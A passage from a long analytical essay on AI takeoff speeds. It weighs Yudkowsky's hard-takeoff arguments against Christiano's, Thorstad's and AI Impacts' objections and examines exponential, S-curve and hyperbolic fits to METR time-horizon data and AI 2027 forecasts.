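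Yudkowsky later looked for signs that intelligence had become harder to improve during human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. The second step took less time than the first, whereas one might expect it to take ten times as long if each improvement was much harder than the last. But these species are arbitrary markers, and the two steps may not represent equal gains in intelligence.

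Brain size provides better evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If additional thinking had brought little benefit, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy. Instead, they grew larger as well as better organised, which suggests that more thinking was still worth the extra energy.

Population genetics also limits how small the benefit of each improvement to the brain could have been. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller advantages would rarely have spread, so the brain could not have kept evolving if each improvement had brought almost no benefit.

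However, a mutation that did little for general problem-solving might still have greatly increased fitness, because a slightly cleverer person could have outcompeted rivals and had many more children. Selection for intelligence probably also became stronger over time, which may have kept up the pace of progress even if improvements were no easier to find.

The comparison with chimpanzees also attributes the achievements of whole societies to individual brains. Humans are far more numerous and can pass on knowledge through speech and writing, so much of the gap may come from a single change, the ability to accumulate knowledge. AI systems trained on human writing already benefit from that change and can't gain from it a second time. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed this threshold. We can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, as AI systems might, and the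 printing press brought large gains long after the invention of writing. This is plausible, but the fossil record doesn't show how much further the ability to accumulate knowledge could improve.

Another weak step in the argument is the move from evolution to engineering. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each stage easier than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead. Evolution, for example, has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times. He would therefore be astonished if it took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. But AI has not gained abilities in the order that evolution did, and its abilities are uneven, so the last stretch to human-level ability might be long. This unevenness could also start a takeoff earlier, since an AI might become excellent at AI research while remaining poor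 at much else.

### Speed, copies and better algorithms

The third premise is that machines can be copied and can run faster than brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky infers that physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster than ours. But he says he can't rule out that the first human-level AI would need so much computing power that it ran more slowly than a person.

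Yudkowsky's evidence about copying includes a 1999 chess match in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of more than 50,000 people. The team chose its moves by vote, with advice from several strong young players, and lost after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their abilities inefficiently. A team of AI systems could have copied its best player's skill to every member. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the result much weaker evidence.

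Faster thinking helps most in fields where thinking takes up most of the time. Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer's mind would mainly make them twice as frustrated about the wait for telescopes. But many laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people are often the limit rather than equipment. He also expects AI to invest in faster instruments once instruments become the main obstacle. Building them would still take time, which could turn a takeoff of days into one of years.

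By 2013 Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. He noted that human thinking has obvious flaws, such as most people's difficulty multiplying two three-digit numbers in their heads, and saw no reason for AI progress to become much harder just above the human level. These flaws are good evidence that better minds are possible, but we can't infer from them how much research it would take to find one.

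### Feedback and the chain reaction

The last premise is that improvements feed back into the research that produces more of them. *Hard takeoff* argues that such a loop should either die out or explode, because steady, moderate growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. One reader replied that this was a false choice, because the post's own equation for reinvestment, dy/dt = my, gives exponential growth for any positive m, and that growth can be slow or fast depending on m.

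The objection is correct for that equation. Yudkowsky answered a similar challenge by arguing that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, so AI progress would probably be either too slow to matter or too fast for people to follow. But early AI progress is not equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, because people design the systems, make the chips and build the data centres, which ties at least the first stages to human timescales.

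Yudkowsky illustrates the feedback with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to (a different quantity from the k in the growth law). A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

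Fermi's team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. The neutron count rose after each step and then levelled off, until a final withdrawal of 12 inches raised k to 1.0006. The count then doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without them, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each round determines whether growth continues, and the time each round takes determines how fast. An AI that could improve by rewriting its software might complete a round in hours, while one that needed a new chip factory would have to wait years.

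Yudkowsky describes three outcomes in these terms. If k is well below 1, AI research runs into diminishing returns and life goes on much as before. If k is slightly above 1, economic growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work. If k is well above 1 and each round is short, there is a hard takeoff.

He says he is illustrating a process, not arguing by analogy. Fermi could calculate k because physicists understood uranium, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. The return on AI research could also start above 1 and later fall below it as the easiest improvements run out.

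### A hard takeoff without self-improvement

AI could also improve abruptly without redesigning itself. None of our ancestors redesigned their brains, yet humans became far more capable than other apes. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, suggests that one improvement made others more useful. For instance, the ability to model other individuals may have led to better models of oneself. If AI research were missing one important piece, adding it could make many existing abilities more useful at once.

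More computing power could also contribute to a hard takeoff. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* cites an argument by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg about a "hardware overhang", in which computers become powerful long before anyone knows how to run human-level AI on them. Once someone finds the right software, they could run it on many existing machines without waiting for new factories.

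A stock of unused hardware was easier to imagine in 2008, when AI projects used little of the world's computing power. Leading developers now use far more of it, so there is less unused hardware to exploit. An overhang could still occur in another form, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that had just trained an AI researcher could use the same machines to run a great many copies.

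### What a smooth record can show

A believer in hard takeoff can accept almost any ordinary trend until AI becomes good enough to transform AI research. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that both he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a more gradual takeoff, would usually predict the near future by extending straight lines. Both therefore expect fairly smooth progress for now, so seeing it does little to support one view over the other.

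This also means the trends Yudkowsky accepts give his view little support. He doesn't say precisely when the break should come, either. In 2013 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would need much more than an improved programming tool, but much less than many high-speed copies of an AI equivalent to the mathematician John von Neumann. A forecaster could watch many years of steady progress without knowing whether AI was close to the threshold.

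The Chicago experiment suggests a better test, which is to measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement. Below the critical point, a constant source of neutrons produces a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). The level is ten times the source at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99, so its rise gives a clear warning that k is approaching 1. Measurements of AI's contribution might give a similar warning, even while capability scores remained on trend, but they would not detect a threshold that depended on a single new idea.

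Yudkowsky also predicted that a self-improving system should either stall without outside help or begin growing rapidly, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. If AI did a growing share of AI research for many years while progress sped up only moderately, that would be evidence against his theory. If software designed by AI brought large, repeated improvements with little extra computing power, that would be evidence for it.

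### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano's main objection is that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one. An AI slightly worse than the first fully general one should be easier to build and have nearly as large an effect on the economy. Weaker systems would therefore transform the world before the strongest ones arrived.

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate, so this is slow only by comparison with a hard takeoff. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance to the faster alternative, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

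The argument assumes that usefulness rises fairly smoothly with ability. Yudkowsky's counterexample is human evolution, where somewhat less intelligent apes did not build even a small industrial economy. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting for good engineers or scientists. Large gains could remain undiscovered until natural selection favoured the relevant abilities. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for ways to make their systems more useful, so they should find many of the gains along the way. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps in AI than in evolution, though it doesn't rule out a discovery that nobody could use until several parts were in place.

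Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021. In a later exchange, Christiano said the implausible part of a sudden takeoff was that someone could spend $1 billion and then earn $100 billion a year. He argued that if investors could see such an opportunity, they would have spent more earlier and captured some of the gains. Yudkowsky objected that after any surprise, someone can find a measure that had risen smoothly all along. Christiano asked him to name trends they disagreed about, so that they could compare forecasts before the results came in.

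Christiano and Yudkowsky found one case where their forecasts differed, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave AI less than a 4% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025, although they wrote their proofs in ordinary language instead of the machine-checkable form that the original challenge required. The result was at least four times as likely under Yudkowsky's view, so someone who had favoured Christiano's by nine to one should then have favoured it by about two to one at most. But a fast advance in mathematics could happen with or without a hard takeoff, so the result is better evidence about how often trends surprise forecasters than about recursive self-improvement.

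People also disagree about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky considers this likely if returns on self-improvement are high. Genetic improvements in early humans never reached chimpanzees, so the gap between the two species kept growing. Economies are different because knowledge crosses borders, and poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting existing technology. He acknowledges that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and says this made a more widely distributed takeoff seem more plausible to him.

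### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that the case for an intelligence explosion after that is too weak. Even exponential growth may fall short of an explosion. If intelligence grew 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and if it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take 20. Advocates usually expect faster growth than that, sustained until machines are far more intelligent than humans, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.

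Thorstad finds the existing arguments weak. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, who could not have designed a computer. This single example comes from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many rounds of improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom derived hyperbolic growth partly from the assumption that AI systems had doubled in capability every 18 months under roughly constant research effort. Thorstad points out that research effort in the chip industry had risen steeply, as Bloom and colleagues found, so Bostrom's figures don't support his conclusion.

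Thorstad also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Ideas get harder to find in other fields as well as in chips. In the United States, $1 billion of inflation-adjusted spending on drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Physical limits and shortages of energy or capital can also end rapid growth. Acceleration is still possible, because a fast-growing AI workforce could outpace the rising difficulty, as in the chip model. But these obstacles make rapid progress in the early rounds weak evidence of rapid progress in later ones.

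Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. This is a strong objection to a takeoff within days, at least until AI finds a way around the slow steps. The objection is much weaker for a takeoff over a few years, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into one year.

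Thorstad's last argument is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other areas, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. He challenged advocates to find a plausible measure of intelligence that had risen exponentially.

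METR's time horizon, published three years later, is a possible answer, but human working time is only a rough guide to intelligence. The horizon also rose while inputs grew exponentially, so its rise does not refute Thorstad's point about returns. The larger problem is that intelligence has no natural unit. Neither Elo points nor the odds of winning, for example, measure how well a chess program would design its successor. The return on AI research is more relevant to a takeoff than the shape of any general capability curve.

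### How often technologies jump

If large jumps were common in other technologies, a sudden jump in AI would need less explanation. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it arrives 95 years early.

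AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years' progress, and 12 (32%) contained a jump of at least 100 years' progress that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Only ten events caused these large, clear jumps, since some events caused jumps in more than one trend. The researchers had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general. Even in this sample, large, clear jumps made up only 14% of total progress on average.

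Nuclear weapons are the closest match to a hard takeoff. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass of material and followed a huge increase in spending. Christiano regards them as about the most abrupt precedent that is still plausible for AI.

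Other jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Planes became faster and flew further for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Then in 1919 a plane crossed non-stop, about four times as fast as the best ships. Someone following the range of planes could have expected this jump, even though it looked sudden in the Atlantic record. AI could likewise improve steadily on many component skills and then quite suddenly become able to do a whole research project.

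The size of a jump also depends on the trend that forecasters extend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, adds that later data can change which trend seems to fit. Steamships' crossing times now look linear, which puts the first non-stop transatlantic flight 500 years ahead of trend, but forecasters at the time might have seen an exponential and been less surprised.

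AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years ahead of the trend in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, an AI model that helped to start the deep-learning boom, won a contest in 2012. These results favour gradual progress, but ten years is a demanding threshold in such a fast-moving field. If a capability doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump is about a 145,000-fold increase. A sudden hundredfold increase would not count, because it would be less than four years ahead of the trend, but it could be large enough to start a hard takeoff.

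## Can early data show whether a curve will bend?

Proponents of a hard takeoff expect AI progress to bend upwards from its exponential trend. Sceptics more often expect it to follow an S-curve that levels off towards a ceiling. Forecasters usually can't settle the dispute by fitting curves to the existing data, because the curves differ by less than the measurement errors until the bend is well under way.

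### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, adds one factor to the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/L)

Here A is the level of the technology, g is its early growth rate and L is the ceiling. *What Can We Learn from the Time Evolution of COVID-19 Epidemic* (2020), which applies the equation to infections in Slovenia, gives a solution equivalent to

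A = L / (1 + e^(−g(t − τ)))

where τ is the time at which A reaches half the ceiling. This is the inflection point. Yearly gains get larger until then and smaller afterwards.

The factor (1 − A/L) is the share of the early growth rate that remains. It is 99% when the technology has reached 1% of its ceiling, 90% at 10% and 50% at the inflection point. The table shows a measure that starts at 1 and initially doubles every year.

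| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years the three curves are within about 3% of one another. After fifteen, the highest is 34 times the lowest.

In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. For the first seven years, an exponential that starts at 1.02 and grows by 97% a year stays within 4% of the curve with a ceiling of 1,000. If each measurement has an error of 10%, a forecaster can't reliably distinguish the two from eight yearly measurements. Yet by year 20, the exponential reaches about 800,000, while the other curve is at about 1,000.

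An S-curve falls below the matching exponential by roughly the fraction of its ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is about 10% lower. Errors of 10% in the data can therefore hide any ceiling more than about ten times the current level. *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) draws the same conclusion for epidemics. Early cases reveal the growth rate, but the eventual number of infections becomes clear only when cases visibly fall below the exponential, and by then many people are already ill.

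A visible slowdown doesn't show whether growth will stop, either. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled an epidemic in which people move in and out of lockdown. Growth slows in much the same way at first, whether or not the lockdown is strict enough to stop it. Cases then peak and fall if the lockdown is strict enough, and otherwise keep growing exponentially at a slower rate.

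A model fitted to Spanish COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020 gave a 26% chance of a peak, with likely futures ranging from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Cases did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome wasn't a clean test of the forecast. The forecasts remained uncertain even with noise-free simulated data, and adding more data didn't always help. For AI, this means that even a clear slowdown might be a shift to a lower growth rate rather than a sign of an approaching ceiling.

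### An S-curve fitted to AI time horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by three University of Pennsylvania researchers, argues that an S-curve fits METR's time horizons at least as well as an exponential does. The researchers used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their simplest fit, a single logistic curve, put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean progress was already slowing when they wrote the paper.

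They also proposed a reason for the slowdown. Language models first improved because developers made them larger and trained them on more data. Then, from late 2024, developers trained them to reason at length before answering. The paper treats these as two technologies whose effects multiply:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a separate S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that the researchers estimated. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its inflection point in June 2026.

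A product of S-curves can look like one long exponential. While all the components are far from their ceilings, their growth rates add together. As each component approaches its ceiling, its contribution to growth disappears and overall growth slows, until the last one levels off and growth stops. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires new components, and the researchers say that progress will plateau unless there are further breakthroughs. Because their model has only two components, it predicts a plateau whatever the data look like, and the data determine only the date. The researchers leave experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough is likely.

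The evidence from the fit itself is weak. The paper reports a mean squared error of 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas the single S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 30, but its squared error would hardly change.

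Another result in the paper shows how much the fitting method matters. When the researchers replaced the two S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875. This version becomes METR's single exponential when γ₂ is zero, so its best fit on the same criterion could not be worse than METR's. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their models have more parameters and that they tested them only on the data used to fit them.

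Later models contradicted the single S-curve. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the best horizons were about two hours, implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*, though the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reports that METR's estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours that lies entirely above the four-hour ceiling.

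METR's original exponential forecast was also inaccurate. It reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, which puts it at only about three hours in early 2026. The two-part model stays close to METR's projection until July 2026, so both were too low, and only AI models released after July can test its prediction of a plateau. The researchers said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

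The newest points, where a bend would first appear, are the least certain. *How to game the METR plot* notes that leading models' horizons moved through the range from one to four hours in 2025, and only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The added tasks reduced the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, which is still more than one doubling.

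The statistical method adds smaller errors. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The scale can also create an apparent bend. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get only a little harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model improving at a steady pace would cross that range unusually fast, and its horizon would seem to accelerate and then slow down.

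### Ten times the first doubling

Other forecasts include an upward bend. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend.

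They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to super-exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the super-exponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take

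4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This is ten times the first doubling. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The table compares this case with constant doubling, at the horizons each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
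| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's, but it adds only eight months if doubling times shrink. The table leaves out other adjustments, including a speed-up from AI's help with research. Lifland and Jurkovic applied this speed-up to every case, so even the growth they called exponential was super-exponential in calendar time.

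In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned the description into a formula. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after time t is

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, whatever the starting horizon H₀. A rerun of the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman coders. In the formula, the horizon takes 44 months to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, then one more month to become infinite.

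AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argues that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is. The whole curve should then move to a later date. This is correct, and the effect is large. If each doubling has always been 10% shorter than the last, the one that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, and the horizon reaches infinity after 163 years. Titotal's objection applies to changing one input while leaving the others alone, not to hyperbolic growth in general.

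titotal also objected that curves with very different forecasts can fit the same data, which is harder to answer. With three adjustable parameters, a version of the AI 2027 curve fitted METR's data about as well as a curve whose doubling rate rose steadily. Both were super-exponential, but for 2030 the first predicted an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each of which fitted the data if one accepted a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. Their forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit and said it relied mainly on conceptual arguments for acceleration, because the recent speed-up was not strong evidence.

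One of its arguments is METR's point that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. The other is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend more on specialised knowledge. Once an AI has the general skills, going from a one-month to a two-month horizon may be easier than going from one day to two.

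If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, going from one month to two months takes about 60% as long as going from one day to two days. titotal doubted this, partly because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Lifland's later intuitive comparisons of short and long tasks implied that each doubling should take 93% as much effort as the last for horizons of hours to weeks, and 70% for weeks to years. The definition of the horizon gives reason to expect an acceleration at some point, but neither argument shows that it had already begun when the horizon was 15 minutes.

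The dispute also exposed a bug that made the model, when run backwards, imply that AI had already accelerated research far more than Jurkovic's estimate of 3% to 30%. Fixing it moved Lifland's median date about nine months later. All the corrections together moved his median under this method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Comparing a model with the past is still worthwhile, even though a good match proves little, because a poor match may reveal a mistake, as it did here.

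AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did. Most of that change came from a different account of how AI speeds up research rather than from new data on the curve.

*Think Fast* (June 2026) compared three fits to AI progress. R-squared, the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.46 for a straight line, 0.87 for an exponential and 0.82 for a hyperbola. This is good evidence against the straight line but only slightly favours the exponential over the hyperbola. The paper also found the hyperbola's end date unstable, which follows from the formula T₀/α. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months when each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 45 months when it is 10% shorter and 30 months when it is 15% shorter. A graph caption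 on the AI 2027 website used 15% while the model used 10%, a difference of 15 months in the end date.

### Calling the bend too early

A common reply to forecasts of rapid AI progress is that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves). Scott Alexander responded to it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential ends but argues that forecasters tend to expect the end too soon.

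One of Alexander's examples is solar power. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that new installations were about to level off, but they kept growing. Another is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. Each new projection showed the decline slowing, while actual birth rates kept falling at about the same pace. He notes that South Korea's birth rate may now have flattened, after many projections that it would. His final example is the S-curve fitted to METR's data.

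Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases can't show how often people predict a bend too early. Some well-known extrapolations have also missed bends. The doomsday equation for world population predicted accelerating growth even after actual growth had slowed, and an exponential fitted to US productivity up to 1983 overshot the next 36 years. A fair test would compare forecasts with and without a bend across many trends, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

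The examples show that believing growth must eventually hit a ceiling doesn't help predict when it will. Solar forecasters also had a specific reason to expect continued growth, since panels kept getting cheaper as production rose. AI forecasters have made the same kind of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts of software engineering for 2026 that seemed much too conservative within about a month. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* goes further, arguing that time horizons are already growing super-exponentially.

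### Lindy's law

For a forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a precise version. Suppose we observe a trend at a random point in its life, and let u be the fraction of that life already over, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend is t years old, its whole life is t/u years, so it has t(1/u − 1) years left. This is more than Y times its present age whenever u is below 1/(1 + Y). The chance of lasting that long is therefore

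P = 1 / (1 + Y)

a result that *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) also derives geometrically.

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Two more years is 2/7 of its age, so the chance that it lasts that long is 1/(1 + 2/7) = 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. The trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

The 22% depends on whether the law describes the median or the average remaining life. Alexander sometimes states it as an average, but under Gott's rule the median is seven years and the average is infinite, because a few trends last extraordinarily long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) instead assumes that the average remaining life is proportional to age. If it equals age, the chance of surviving from age 7 to age 9 is (7/9)², or 60%, and the chance of ending within those two years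 rises to 40%.

The starting date matters just as much. Dating the trend from AlexNet in 2012 would make it 14 years old and reduce Gott's estimate of the chance that it changes within two years to 12.5%. A forecaster who thinks a new, faster trend began in 2024 would get 50%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the change. An acceleration would end an exponential trend too, so the chance of a plateau within two years must be lower than the chance of any change.

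There are also objections to the derivation. An earlier paper with the same title, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that Gott's rule follows if we know that something is under way but don't know its age. Once we know its age, the rule holds only if the prior probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T. This prior gives lifetimes of 1 to 10 years the same weight as lifetimes of 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years and so on without end.

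*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* calls it unreasonable to use age alone to predict the lifespan of ordinary things such as the Berlin Wall, which Gott saw in 1969, eight years after it was built. We usually know something about how long walls, governments or technologies last. For instance, if a trend had the same known chance of ending every year, its age would not help us predict how much longer it would last.

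World population is a useful test of Gott's rule. When von Foerster and colleagues published the doomsday equation in 1960, they traced the trend back about 1,960 years. Gott's rule would have given the trend a 1% chance of ending within 20 years, but population growth peaked in the late 1960s and then fell below what the equation predicted. One case can't refute a rule about probabilities, but here the limit on how fast people can have children was a better guide to when the trend would end than its age was.

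### What knowledge of limits adds

A curve's ceiling is the parameter that is hardest to estimate from early data, but a known limit can supply it. In an epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease limits how many more cases there can be. In aviation, the speed record rose through several generations of engines and then stalled at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Alexander suggests that an engineer could have worked out the limit of the last generation of engines, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay to develop the next one.

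One example from AI is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also gave to people. The best AI score in early 2025 was about 0.6. To predict when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, it came out barely above the latest score. That was clearly wrong, since a tenth of the human attempts had scored about 1.22 or more. But the human scores couldn't establish that 2 was right either, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5.

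Nobody knows the ceiling for AI as a whole, but forecasters know something about the inputs. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms contribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units by which capability rises each year. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at that pace, their conversion formula implies that time horizons would double every seven or eight months instead of every four. Growth would be slower but still exponential, as in Castro and colleagues' model. Algorithms might also improve more slowly without more computing power for experiments, which would make the slowdown sharper.

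The curves can be told apart by measuring the proportional growth rate, which is constant on an exponential, falls linearly as the level rises on a logistic curve, and rises with the level on a hyperbola. Successive doubling times show the difference. This table starts from an underlying doubling time of 4.5 months and assumes the logistic curve has a ceiling at 16 times the current level.

| Doubling | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter | S-curve near its ceiling |
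|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Second | 4.5 months | 4.1 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 3.6 months | 7.1 months |
| Fourth | 4.5 months | 3.3 months | Never finishes |

After two doublings, the exponential and the accelerating curve are only about two weeks apart. The gap reaches 4.5 months only after five or six doublings, when the horizon has grown at least 32-fold. If a model's measured horizon is off by a factor of two, the model shifts by a whole doubling. With METR's margins of error, it could therefore take nearly two years to tell these curves apart. The S-curve would be easier to recognise, but only in its last doubling or two.

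More long tasks with measured human completion times would help forecasters detect a bend sooner. Forecasters could also track the causes of progress. Slower growth in computing power, or smaller gains from each increase in it, would be early evidence of a downward bend. An upward bend should show up first as a growing contribution by AI to its own development, provided that better research tools bring enough further progress to sustain the feedback.

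## Can AI research feed on itself strongly enough?

Better AI can speed up AI research, but every improvement also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Once AI does most of the research, progress will accelerate if the speedup outweighs the growing difficulty, and slow down if it doesn't. Economists model this balance with a standard equation, and several researchers have estimated its parameters from the history of software.

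### Jones's law of ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

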